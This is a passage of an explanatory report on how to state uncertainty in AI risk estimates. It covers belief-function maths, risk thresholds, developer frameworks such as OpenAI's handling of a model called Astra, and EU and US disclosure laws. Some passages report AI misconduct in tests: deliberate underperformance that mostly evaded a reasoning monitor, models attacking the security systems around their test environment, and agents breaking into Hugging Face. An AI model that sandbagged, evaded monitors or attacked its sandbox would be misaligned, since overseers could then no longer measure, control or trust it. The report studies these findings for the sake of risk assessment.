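Lohn presents the shared Belief as a mathematical possibility, not a finding. No one asked the groups for triplets, and the reasons they gave suggest their Beliefs differ. The concerned group pointed to more intelligent species wiping out less intelligent ones, while the sceptics thought sweeping changes tend to be slow.

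The probabilities in the table also depend on Lohn's formula, which leaves out I. In the second row, the 25% comes from only 0.2% of the total weight. Another common rule divides I equally between the two outcomes. It would raise the die's probability from 33% to 42%, the sceptics' from 0.1% to 25%, and the concerned group's in the second row from 25% to 50%. An analyst who reports a triplet should therefore say how to convert it, or readers could arrive at quite different probabilities.

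### Combining two experts

If one expert is 15% certain of catastrophe and another is 20% certain, an analyst has to decide what the remaining 85% and 80% mean before combining the two estimates.

If the remainder is ignorance, neither expert has any evidence against catastrophe, so Plausibility is 1. The combined weight on ignorance is 0.85 × 0.8, or 0.68, which leaves a Belief of 0.32. This is higher than either expert's own Belief because each is assumed to have a separate reason for worry.

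If the experts assign the remaining weight to no catastrophe, they partly contradict each other. The weight on which they agree is 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03 for catastrophe and 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68 for no catastrophe. The other 0.29 is conflict. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and scales up the rest, so Belief in catastrophe is 0.03/0.71, or 0.042. Plausibility is the same because no weight is assigned to ignorance. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, which gives a Belief of 0.03 and a Plausibility of 0.03 + 0.29, or 0.32.

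Lohn also works out the case where an analyst considers each expert only 30% reliable, multiplies both parts of each judgement by 0.3 and treats the other 0.7 as ignorance.

| Meaning of the remainder | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Either | 0.32 | 1 |
| Certainty against | Dempster's | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Certainty against | Yager's | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| Certainty against, experts 30% reliable | Dempster's | 0.078 | 0.58 |
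| Certainty against, experts 30% reliable | Yager's | 0.076 | 0.59 |

The experts' two answers are the same in every row, yet Belief varies about tenfold and Plausibility ranges from 4.2% to 100%. Lohn proposes asking experts how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will occur and how strong the evidence is that it will not, which would remove some of the guesswork. The analyst would still have to choose the rule and decide how reliable the experts are.

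Both rules also assume that the experts' evidence is independent, an assumption that matters more as the group grows. If ten experts each said 15% and the other 85% represented ignorance, Belief would be about 80%. If the 85% instead counted against the outcome, Dempster's rule would give about 3 in 100 million. But if all ten were repeating the conclusion of the same paper, the combined estimate should stay at 15%.

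Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling, which works somewhat like an average, for experts who assess the same evidence. With the two 30%-reliable experts, it gives a Belief of 0.052, between their individual values of 0.045 and 0.06. AI risk experts draw on much of the same literature, so pooling is probably the safer choice, though it would undercount any evidence that only one expert has.

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities, also gives Dempster's figure of 0.042 if both experts began at 50% and lowered their estimates because of separate evidence. If they had begun at 1% and raised their estimates to 15% and 20%, the theorem would give about 81%. The combined figure can therefore depend heavily on a starting point that neither expert stated.

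Lohn says an important shortcoming is that there are several techniques with "strange and varied outcomes". The mathematician Lotfi Zadeh gave a famous example. One doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis, another is 99% sure of concussion, and each gives a brain tumour 1%. Combining their opinions with Dempster's rule gives certainty that the patient has a tumour, because that is the only diagnosis both doctors consider possible.

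Lohn also acknowledges that Belief and Plausibility, like probability, are attempts to "quantify the unknowable". They may even be less accurate, since analysts have had more practice with probabilities. His main argument for them is that they make risks easier to think and talk about, but he cites no test of whether readers understand them. Many readers would probably take "a Plausibility of 99.85%" to mean that catastrophe is almost certain.

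Lohn expects that high ignorance may produce "alarmingly large plausibility numbers" and prompt stronger policies. But any claim, however far-fetched, has a Plausibility of 100% when nobody has evidence against it. A high Plausibility can justify looking for evidence, but it is a poor reason for burdensome restrictions unless the claim also has some Belief.

### Interval probabilities and grades of knowledge

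An interval probability gives a lower and an upper value instead of a single figure. For one person's evidence, it can carry the same information as a triplet. The half-seen die has an interval from 1/6 to 4/6, and the triplet [0.1, 0.5, 0.4] becomes 10% to 50%. Lohn warns that Belief and Plausibility may no longer bound a probability once an analyst combines the judgments of experts who disagree. A government that wants to see how much each expert knows could therefore ask each for an interval and leave the intervals uncombined.

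Reporting an interval also follows Narayanan and Kapoor's advice, because policymakers can see which policies suit a whole range of estimates. In the example of the $10 trillion disaster, a probability of 1% to 10% means that halving the risk saves between $50 billion and $500 billion on average. A measure costing $20 billion is worthwhile throughout that range, and one costing $1 trillion is not worthwhile anywhere in it. For a measure costing $200 billion, the government has to decide how cautious to be or gather more evidence.

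Cosmos Institute argues that some governments fund pandemic preparedness without a headline probability. That is right about single figures, but Britain's risk register does use bands of likelihood. The limits of a range need as much justification as a single figure does. A sceptic who rejects 5% as a guess can also reject a lower limit of 1%, and a range wide enough to satisfy everyone may rule out hardly any policy.

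Grading the knowledge behind an estimate deals with this objection more directly. Wilson and colleagues report some consensus among risk scientists that a probability with such a grade is more informative, trustworthy and justifiable than one with other kinds of uncertainty judgement. Their criteria, proposed by Roger Flage and Terje Aven, are whether the assumptions are reasonable, whether there are enough reliable data, whether experts agree and how well they understand the process. An estimate of ordinary card fraud might meet all four, while an estimate of extinction from AI would do badly on each.

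Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar judgement using work by Jeffrey Friedman and Richard Zeckhauser on why two identical probabilities can deserve different levels of confidence. They find that AI extinction forecasts lack a sound basis in evidence and that reasonable opinions about them vary widely. A label such as "5%, weak knowledge" would give policymakers both the estimate and a warning about these weaknesses. *We're all going to die?*, an essay on international relations, similarly accepts percentages if everyone understands that they express subjective confidence rather than mathematical odds.

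A grade of "weak" would apply to both 0.1% and 25%, so it cannot help a minister choose between them. It also doesn't show which evidence is missing. One expert may have modest evidence of danger and none of safety, while another has the reverse, and both would receive the same grade. Asking Lohn's two questions would distinguish these experts, and the minister could do so without using either combination rule.

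## Comparing an uncertain risk with a safety threshold

A risk threshold is a level of risk or capability at which a developer or regulator requires specified action, such as stronger safeguards or a delayed release. A point estimate falls on one side of the threshold, but a range can span it, in which case the decision depends on which part of the range the rule uses.

### Four rules for one range

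In the ransomware example with three uncertain factors, the expected loss had a median of $10m a year, a mean of about $21m and a 90% range of about $1.4m to $73m. Suppose a regulator will approve an AI system only if the expected loss from its misuse is no more than $25m a year.

| What the regulator compares with the limit | Value | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Median | $10m | Pass |
| Mean | $21m | Pass |
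| Top of the 90% range | $73m | Fail |
| Chance that the expected loss exceeds $25m | 22% | Depends on the chance the regulator accepts |

The 22% comes from the distribution of the expected loss, which is a bell curve on a log scale with a standard deviation of 1.21. The limit is 2.5 times the median, so it lies ln 2.5 ÷ 1.21, or 0.76, standard deviations above the median. About 22% of a bell curve lies above that point.

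The median and the top of the range are special cases of the last rule. A regulator who uses the median accepts up to a 50% chance of exceeding the limit, and one who uses the top of the 90% range accepts up to 5%. The equivalent figure for the mean depends on the curve, and is about 27% for this one.

Using the median makes sense if wrongly approving a system is about as bad as wrongly refusing it and either mistake is easy to reverse. It also prevents a few extreme assumptions from changing the result. But the median doesn't reflect how large the losses could be. If the three factors rose and fell together perfectly, the median would still be $10m and the system would still pass, although the mean would be $91m. The companies that criminals attack would bear the losses from that mistake, though they had no say in the rule.

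The mean takes the size of the losses into account, so it suits a government that approves many systems and can offset bad outcomes with good ones. If it approved a hundred systems like this one, total losses would probably be fairly close to a hundred times the mean. This holds only if the errors in the estimates are independent, which they would not be if every estimate relied on the same flawed benchmark. The mean also depends on the upper tail, which experts know least about. Widening the 90% range to $1.1m–$93m, with the same median, would raise the mean to the $25m limit.

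Using the top of the range protects the people who could be harmed, but puts the burden of uncertainty on the developer and its customers, some of whom would be security teams who wanted the system for defence. The rule gives developers a good reason to fund research that might narrow the range, but also a reason to report a narrow range without doing the research. For example, the middle 50% of this distribution ends at $23m, so a developer who chose that range could report that even its upper end was below the limit.

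Setting a maximum chance of exceeding the limit makes explicit how much worse the regulator considers a wrongful approval than a wrongful refusal. If wrongly approving a system is *k* times as bad as wrongly refusing it, and the chance of exceeding the limit is *p*, the regulator should refuse when *p* × *k* is greater than 1 − *p*. When *p* is 22%, the regulator should refuse if *k* is greater than about 3.5. The 5% rule implies a *k* of 19, and the median rule implies a *k* of 1.

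This calculation treats an expected loss of $26m the same as one of $260m. If the factors moved together perfectly, the chance of exceeding $25m would rise only from 22% to 33%, while the mean would more than quadruple. A regulator worried about extreme losses could therefore also set a higher limit and permit a much smaller chance of exceeding it.

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* finds that nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations all combine firm guarantees against unacceptable events with probability estimates for the wider range of risks. It proposes that AI developers model the risk, independent experts audit the model, and regulators compare the result with a tolerance they have already set. Setting the rule for that comparison in advance matters as much as setting the tolerance, because anyone who sees the estimated range first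 can pick the rule that gives the answer they want.

### When a test score is only a lower bound

AI developers' own thresholds mostly concern what a model can do, which is only one input to calculating risk. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels, High and Critical, for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI's ability to improve itself. The levels are meant to show when a model could contribute to "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses.

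OpenAI regards any single round of testing as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what a model can do, because users may later find better ways to draw out its abilities. A score above a threshold is therefore good evidence that the model has crossed it, but a score below the threshold is weaker evidence that it has not.

Four biology tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for the model's release, show how the result of a comparison can depend on which value is used. Astra refused to answer some questions, so OpenAI calculated each score twice, first counting refusals as failures and then as successes. The second score is a cautious upper bound on how well the model would have done if it had answered every question.

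| Test | Indicative threshold for High | Refusals count as failures | Refusals count as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published laboratory protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Unwritten laboratory knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra crosses two of the four thresholds on the lower scores and three on the higher ones. The test of unwritten knowledge has only 60 questions, and refusals account for the 16-question difference between its two scores. OpenAI used the higher scores and treated Astra as High "precautionarily". It added that two of the tests may have become too easy to be useful.

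OpenAI reasoned differently about the Critical level for biology. Astra scored below the indicative threshold on all four current tests, and OpenAI concluded that it did not need to treat the model as Critical. Astra came closest on a test of predicting how well variants of a virus shell will package, scoring 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600. The other three results were much further below their thresholds, but OpenAI says those thresholds were difficult to set, and it relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. OpenAI does not say how far below a threshold a model must score for it to rule out the capability.

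A margin would be especially useful if a model might deliberately underperform. The *Preparedness Framework* calls for handling that case with a testing method that overcomes the problem or a conservative upper bound on the result. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on 400 questions about dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions Astra had deliberately got wrong. Astra was following instructions, so this doesn't show that it would underperform without being told to. OpenAI still concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model that did.

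### What "cannot rule out" means

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

On 7 August 2026, before Astra's release, OpenAI announced it could not rule out that the model had reached this level. Its wording became firmer over the next four weeks.

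| Date | OpenAI's wording | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | "cannot rule out" | The threshold lies within the plausible range |
| 18 August | "preliminary evidence" that Astra "may meet" the threshold | Some evidence points to Critical |
| 1 September | "We now believe Astra meets" the threshold | OpenAI's judgement is that Astra is Critical |
| 3 September | "we determined that Astra reaches the Critical level" | Formal classification |

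The first statement comes from OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the second from its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* and the third from its *Path to Astra* (2026). The fourth is in the system card.

"Cannot rule out" describes the upper end of a range, so it would be true whether OpenAI thought the chance that Astra was Critical was 10% or 90%. The phrase also depends on how good the tests are, since a developer with few tests can rule out very little. To interpret it, a policymaker needs to know what result would have allowed the company to rule the capability out.

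Acting on an upper bound was still sensible because waiting for proof would have left a possibly Critical model under weaker controls. OpenAI tightened security, began monitoring all agentic uses of Astra and paused activities that did not yet meet the new requirements. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) conveyed the uncertainty by reporting that the assessment was preliminary and that OpenAI had not classified Astra as Critical.

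An official who took "cannot rule out" to mean "has crossed" would have expected a stricter response than the one OpenAI described. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI must halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. In August, without a formal classification, OpenAI paused only some of the work. It restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra on 28 August, after bringing in new security requirements, and announced the Critical designation four days later.

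### The evidence for the Critical designation

By September OpenAI had more evidence, though some of it was weaker than it looked. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in software that runs code inside web browsers, but some of those flaws may have been in its training data. In one case it failed to exploit the flaw it was being tested on, recalled a different one and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a second set, of 20 flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended, and Astra far outperformed its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on that set.

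OpenAI's experts also had Astra attack a widely used browser and an operating system, without giving it technical advice. After 29 hours, it broke into a version of the browser that lacked some of the usual protections, and it needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It found a way to gain full control of the operating system from an ordinary account within 12 hours.

Irregular, a security company that tested Astra for OpenAI, found less reason for a Critical rating. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. However, Irregular saw "no successful attacks on fully hardened targets", and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

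OpenAI's definition requires success against "many" hardened systems, but its expert tests cover one browser and one operating system. A strict reader could argue that Astra had not crossed the threshold. The *Preparedness Framework* lets OpenAI weigh all the evidence instead of applying a fixed score, and since tests tend to understate what a model can do, it seems right to be cautious and treat the threshold as crossed. But a company could also use this flexibility to avoid a Critical rating, and outsiders would have trouble telling whether its judgement was fair.

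### From capability to remaining risk

After classifying Astra as Critical, OpenAI then had to decide whether its safeguards made the model safe enough to release. It concluded that they "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". The *Preparedness Framework* does not define "sufficiently" with a probability or state how confident OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, the internal committee that reviews releases, has to be.

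OpenAI was cautious about what Astra could do and published its reasons. The risk that remained after safeguards matters more to the public, but OpenAI gave no probability or range for it. Its internal Safeguards Report is supposed to assess that risk and note any limitations, but OpenAI published only a summary because some details could help attackers.

The system card does give ranges for individual tests. In one, Astra refused 91.5% of requests that used tricks to get help with cyberattacks, with a 95% confidence interval of 88.4% to 94.4%. *Path to Astra*, published two days earlier, gave only the 91.5% figure. The interval covers chance variation in one set of deliberately difficult requests, and the test left out the other safeguards that protect the released model, so neither the refusal rate nor its interval estimates the chance of severe harm.

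A result of zero also needs an upper bound. OpenAI gave models very difficult hacking tasks in a simulated test environment, where they could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. If a model misbehaves in none of 100 independent tests, its true rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. After 1,000 such tests, the upper bound would be about 0.3%. Both bounds apply only to situations like those in the test. On 9 September, OpenAI updated the system card to warn that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

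Several safeguards together are even harder to assess because they may miss the same attacks. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes layers of protection that include isolated test environments and close monitoring. Suppose each of three layers misses 10% of attacks. Only 0.1% of attacks would get past all three if the layers failed independently, but 10% would if they all missed the same ones. For biological risks, OpenAI trains the model's refusals separately from its other safeguards to make shared failures less likely. That should help, but a policymaker would need evidence of how often the layers fail together before relying on the 0.1% figure.

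OpenAI said it was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework* after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a security test in July 2026 (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). A new version could define "sufficiently" and state what evidence would rule out a capability.

### "Very low" risk

Anthropic sums up some of its assessments in a grade. In its sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, it argues that the overall risk is "very low but not negligible". Sabotage risk here means the risk that a model acts on its own in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe, so the grade excludes harm caused mainly by people who misuse the model.

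Later system cards use the same grade for different levels of risk. The summary of Anthropic's June *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 assigns the model "very low alignment risk, though higher than for previous Sonnet models". The July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 compares that model with Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had also graded "very low". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, quotes the resulting assessment as "very low, but higher than for models released before Mythos Preview".

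None of these statements gives a probability, a range or a time period. The comparisons usefully show that the risk has risen, but not whether it rose by a tenth or tenfold. Without a published boundary between "very low" and "low", even a change of grade would be hard to interpret. A regulator with a numerical limit could not tell whether a "very low" risk exceeded it.

Verbal grades also can't be added up. Anthropic's wider risk report on Opus 4.6 covers separate pathways to harm, such as a model sabotaging research at another AI developer or distorting decisions inside a major government. Suppose an assessor graded eight independent pathways "very low". The total risk would be about 0.8% if that meant 0.1% each, but almost 8% if it meant 1% each.

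A developer can also apply one model's risk grade to the next. According to the essay *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, Anthropic wrote no new risk report for Claude Opus 4.8 because the model was no more advanced than Claude Mythos Preview. This saves work and may well be sound, but any mistake in the assessment of Mythos Preview would carry over. The essay argues that the card's reassurance sometimes goes further than its evidence. It questions whether the tests measure what they are meant to measure, whether the model knew it was being tested, and whether the AI judges were too similar to the model they assessed. It does not claim that any of these problems shows Opus 4.8 is unsafe, but they are reasons to doubt the basis for the grade, and a wider numerical range alone would not reveal them.

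### What the law asks developers to disclose

The European Union's AI Act defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) point out in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* that neither the Act nor the European Commission's guidance sets a method for calculating this risk. Providers of high-risk systems must still reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level. In some cases, a provider can take its system out of the high-risk category by judging that the system poses no significant risk.

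Gasiola and colleagues warn that this freedom allows "risk hacking", in which a provider chooses its measurements to obtain a lower classification. The $25m example shows how easy this could be, because a provider could pass by using the median and would not have to publish a false number.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI goes further. Developers can sign it to help show that they comply with the Act, and signatories agree to model how serious, large-scale risks could arise and to estimate their probability and severity. But they may express an estimate as a probability distribution, a matrix or just a qualitative score such as "moderate".

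The Code handles uncertainty mainly through a safety margin. Developers define their own risk tiers and must leave a margin for the limits of their assessments, including tests that fail to draw out a model's full abilities. A template from METR (2025), based on the Code, also has developers compare their results with risk tiers and set margins according to the level of uncertainty. The margin in effect bases decisions on risk nearer the upper end of the range of estimates, although each developer still chooses how large the margin is.

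Developers explain those margins in a report to the Commission's AI Office. Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and they can remove sensitive information. An EU official may therefore know how much room a developer left for error while a national legislator does not.

California's SB 53 puts more emphasis on publication. Large developers must publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment and its results before or when they release a new frontier model. They must also disclose how much outside evaluators were involved, and violations can cost up to $1 million each, as TensorFeed notes. The law does not require the summary to include a probability or range, but it forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which might discourage a developer from using a reassuring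 grade that its own evidence contradicted.

Developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. State law exempts these summaries from public-records requests. If a developer is already worried about a model during training, as Astra's was, the public could therefore learn about the risk much later than the state does.

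OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is designed to meet the California law and to serve as the public summary of the company's framework under the EU Code. The California law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of damage, a much lower threshold than OpenAI's for severe harm. A cyberattack that cost $5 billion would be a catastrophe under the law but fall far below the threshold in the *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI's assurance that it has "sufficiently" minimised severe harm therefore does not establish whether a model poses a catastrophic risk under the California law.

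New York's amended RAISE Act closely follows the California law. It also relies on developers to publish their frameworks and summaries of their assessments, without prescribing a numerical range.

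## Reporting practices that keep the range attached

The European, Californian and New York rules all let developers choose how to word their estimates, so the people who draft the summary, the press release and the briefing largely decide whether those documents include a range.

*Presenting and communicating uncertainty*, part of an online toolkit for UK government analysts, describes how a range can disappear through "message distortion". An analyst gives a colleague a central number with its caveats, the colleague passes on only the number, and the minister never learns that there were caveats. The toolkit's most useful advice is to build the uncertainty into the figures, because a colleague can leave out a footnote by accident but would have to remove uncertainty from the figures deliberately.

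Nobody appears to have tested the practices below on AI risk estimates. Some are supported by evidence from other subjects, such as health news and unemployment statistics, and others only by the judgement of practitioners.

### Put the range and its label inside the sentence

The toolkit recommends writing "between 1,200 and 1,800" rather than "1,500", so that no estimate appears without its range. The BBC trial and the online experiments suggest that this does little to reduce trust.

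Deciding whether to print a best estimate as well is harder. Readers may assume that every value in a bare range is equally likely. In the ransomware example, where the expected loss runs from $1.4m to $73m a year, such a reader would expect about $37m, well above both the median of $10m and the mean of $21m. Adding the central value corrects this, but it also lets the next writer quote that number without the range. In one of the online experiments, trust fell when the range appeared without its central value, so printing both in one phrase seems better.

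Labeling the range prevents a different mistake, reading the spread among experts as uncertainty about the risk itself. Few ministers will understand "(IQR 1–25%)", and an editor can easily cut it. A report can instead state the same result, from AI Impacts' latest survey, as "Half of the researchers answered between 1% and 25%". An editor would have to delete the subject of that sentence to shorten it to "1% to 25%". The closest evidence that this helps is the IPCC experiment, in which readers interpreted probability terms better when the sentence included the numerical range.

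The toolkit also warns against using 95% intervals by default. Analysts should ask how much risk the decision-maker wants to plan for, choose the interval to match, and explain in words how to read it.

A label can also show which way an estimate is likely to be wrong. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 22 experts, who noted that many current models may give only a lower bound because they cover a fraction of the ways AI could cause harm. The paper calls for methods to establish whether an estimate is a lower bound, a central value or an upper bound. This can be difficult when some of a model's simplifications lower its total and others raise it, as in the study of AI-enabled cybercrime.

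Printing the 25th and 75th percentiles beside a median keeps disagreement visible. For example, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the American research organisation RAND, describes forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel. In its account, one-quarter of the experts gave AI an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem (one of a famous set of mathematical problems) by 2040, while another quarter gave only 30%. These are presumably the 75th and 25th percentiles, so the two quarters gave *at least* 81% and *at most* 30%, qualifiers that even a careful summary can lose. The review's summary also gives 2047 as the median date for machines that outperform people at every task, without percentiles.

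### Keep the condition and the period next to the number

According to the toolkit, a "10% chance of rain" is meaningless without a time and a place. An AI forecast that gives a date also needs to specify the event. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is widely deployed and when it affects society. A computer scientist who predicts artificial general intelligence by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

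Putting an estimate and its qualifiers in one sentence lets a journalist quote them together, but doesn't guarantee that the journalist will. News outlets cut the condition from the start of Jacob Coxon's warning and the time period from the end of Evan Hubinger's. These cases suggest putting the condition in the middle, as in "experts who assume rapid progress give a 10% chance", so that it stays if either end is cut. Nobody has tested this, and an editor could still remove the condition.

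### Show which assumption moves the answer

People who repeat an estimate usually drop its assumptions before they drop its range. One remedy is a tornado diagram, a chart with a bar for each assumption. Each bar shows how far the result moves when the analyst varies that assumption and holds the others at their central values. The longest bar goes at the top, which gives the chart its funnel shape.

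Suppose better data narrowed the ranges in the ransomware example to 80 to 125 attempts a year and $5m to $20m per successful attack, while the success rate still ranged from 0.32% to 3.2% and all the medians stayed the same. If we vary one input at a time and hold the others at their medians, the expected annual loss ranges from $8m to $12.5m for attempts, $5m to $20m for cost, and $3.2m to $32m for the success rate. A summary with room for only one assumption should therefore include the success rate, so that a minister can see what research to pay for. It could read "about $10m a year, but $3m or $32m if attacks succeed at the lowest or highest plausible rate".

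The method can mislead when the effect of one assumption depends on another. A gang that can break into 20 companies a year and negotiate 20 ransoms would still end up with 20 ransoms if it doubled only one of these capacities, so neither change would lengthen a bar. An AI system that doubled both would double the damage. Checking combinations quickly becomes laborious, since five assumptions form 10 pairs and ten form 45. Jackson and colleagues add that most current models treat their inputs as independent, although an AI system good at writing malicious software is probably also good at avoiding detection.

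Sensitivity tests can still provide reassurance, because an error in an input matters less if a large change in that input barely affects the result. However, the tests cannot show that the model describes the world correctly, because they check only how the model behaves.

### Let readers check the claim and its age

Linking each claim in a summary to the exact passage behind it lets readers find any distortion, though it doesn't prevent it. Such a link would have helped readers of the International AI Safety Report notice its two conflicting figures for growth in computing power.

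Copying the original wording also helps. The toolkit cites research by Ribeiro and colleagues (2019) as evidence that people preserve a message better when they pass on selected phrases than when they paraphrase it. An exact quotation can still be incomplete, though. One news report, for example, left out an Anthropic employee's words "or similarly bad outcomes".

Somebody also has to check that the linked source supports the claim. Sarma and colleagues had language models draft most of their review, and the drafts sometimes contained misattributed quotations or citations to papers that did not exist. The team checked every reference against the original. An office that uses AI to write briefings will need to do the same, because a link can make a mistaken claim look reliable.

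Stating when an estimate will next be revised helps keep people from quoting an old estimate as new. AI Impacts did not publish answers from December 2024 until September 2026. A fixed schedule may be too slow, since four leading developers released major models within 25 days in late 2025. Most participants in the workshop thought that new evidence, not only the calendar, should prompt updates, such as a much more capable model, a new kind of attack or the failure of a core assumption. Jackson and colleagues suggest recording the evidence for each assumption and the confidence in it, so that modellers know which assumptions a new finding affects.

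Sarma and colleagues propose similar triggers, such as an AI system completing a several-week software project without human help. But they warn against tying automatic policy responses to these triggers, because AI has already passed several remarkable milestones without much change in policy. Using a trigger only to reopen the estimate avoids most of that problem. A briefing could say "valid until the next survey, or until an AI system completes a several-week software project without human help".

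### From a worst case to a family of risk curves

A summary can report uncertainty only if the analysts have worked it out. In 1996, Elisabeth Paté-Cornell, a risk analyst at Stanford University, described six levels of uncertainty analysis. The table applies them to ransomware.

| Level | What the analyst reports | Example | What a policymaker can do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A hazard | Criminals could use AI for ransomware | Order an investigation, or a ban if it costs little |
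| 1 | The worst case | 316 attacks all succeed and cost $32m each, about $10bn in total | Check whether the country could cope |
| 2 | A plausible upper bound | $73m a year | Set a safety margin |
| 3 | A best estimate | $10m a year | Rank this risk roughly against others |
| 4 | One risk curve | 24% chance of losing at least $30m in a year | Weigh the cost of a defence against the chance of each loss |
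| 5 | A family of risk curves | 0.4%, 8% or 62%, depending on the success rate | Also judge whether to pay for research first |

A worst case is easy to understand, but it doesn't show how likely the outcome is, and someone can always imagine a worse one. A plausible upper bound is more realistic, though analysts may disagree about what is plausible. A best estimate leaves out the caution built into these figures, so it doesn't show how bad things could get.

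*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* uses an established definition of risk that combines what can happen, how likely it is and how much harm it does. A risk curve combines likelihood and harm by showing, for each possible loss, the chance of losing at least that much. For example, suppose criminals make exactly 100 attempts a year and each success costs $10m. Only the success rate is uncertain, and the analyst considers three values equally likely.

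| Success rate | At least $10m | At least $20m | At least $30m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.32% | 27% | 4% | 0.4% |
| 1% | 63% | 26% | 8% |
| 3.2% | 96% | 83% | 62% |
| Average of the three | 62% | 38% | 24% |

The last row is a single risk curve, Paté-Cornell's level 4, and the three rows above it are a family of curves, level 5. The percentages within each of those three rows reflect chance, while the differences between the rows reflect ignorance. An official who saw only the 24% could buy insurance sensibly, but would not know that learning the success rate might move the figure close to zero or above 50%.

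AI risk reports mostly use the lower levels. The International AI Safety Report describes loss of control without giving a probability, which is close to level 0. A survey median is a level 3 estimate. To produce a family of curves, SaferAI's cyber models would need the second layer of simulation that the modellers left out.

Not every decision needs the highest level. A credible worst case may be enough to justify a cheap precaution.

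### Scenarios in place of a date

The RAND review mainly recommends using forecasts of artificial general intelligence to structure scenarios, rather than as point estimates to optimise around. Sarma and colleagues think governments should prepare for the early arrival of very capable AI the way military planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan, without first agreeing on how likely it is. The review contains little advice on wording or charts.

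They also want conditional forecasts of how a policy, such as a particular investment or agreement, would change the chance of an event.

The review's most reusable format is a table that lists each kind of evidence with a robustness rating, what it shows and its main limitation. The shift towards earlier forecasts is rated "High" and specific predicted dates are rated "Low", so a reader can accept that expectations have moved without relying on a specific date such as 2030 or 2047. The ratings describe how consistent and independent the signals are, so "High" does not mean that the forecasts will be accurate.

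The layout of scenarios can suggest probabilities that nobody intended. The toolkit advises giving unweighted scenarios equal prominence and using an even number of them, because readers may take the middle one as the most likely. The OECD's four scenarios follow that advice. The Forecasting Research Institute uses three, but its experts considered the middle one the most likely, so readers who assume the same would do little harm.

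### One forecast written three ways

The Institute's panel forecast of an AI catastrophe by 2100 has two medians, 2% under slow progress and 10% under rapid progress. A headline could read:

> Experts' median risk of AI catastrophe by 2100: 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid

A briefing has room for the definitions:

> The median expert surveyed in May and June 2026 sees a 2% chance that AI causes a catastrophe killing over a tenth of humanity by 2100 if AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and a 10% chance if AI in 2030 matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

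The table version needs a title, "Chance that by 2100 AI causes a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years (AI experts, May–June 2026)".

| AI progress up to 2030 | Median | Middle half of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Slow: a capable assistant | 2% | Not in the published summary |
| In between | Not in the published summary | Not in the published summary |
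| Rapid: matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks | 10% | Not in the published summary |

Each version loses something.

| Part of the estimate | Headline | Briefing sentence | Table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Condition | Named but not defined | Kept | Kept |
| Event | Only "catastrophe" | Loses the five-year limit | Kept |
| Survey date | Lost | Kept | Kept |
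| Expert spread | Lost | Lost | Missing, but the gap shows |
| Result for progress in between | Lost | Lost | Missing, but the gap shows |
| Each expert's own uncertainty | Lost | Lost | Lost |

The table's empty cells are useful because they prompt an official to ask the Institute for the missing figures. The headline and the briefing sentence look complete without those figures.

"Experts see a 2% to 10% risk of AI catastrophe" would be a worse headline, though it is shorter and contains a range. Readers would probably mistake 2% and 10%, the median answers to two different questions, for the limits of expert opinion. Up to half the experts may have given more than 10% under rapid progress.

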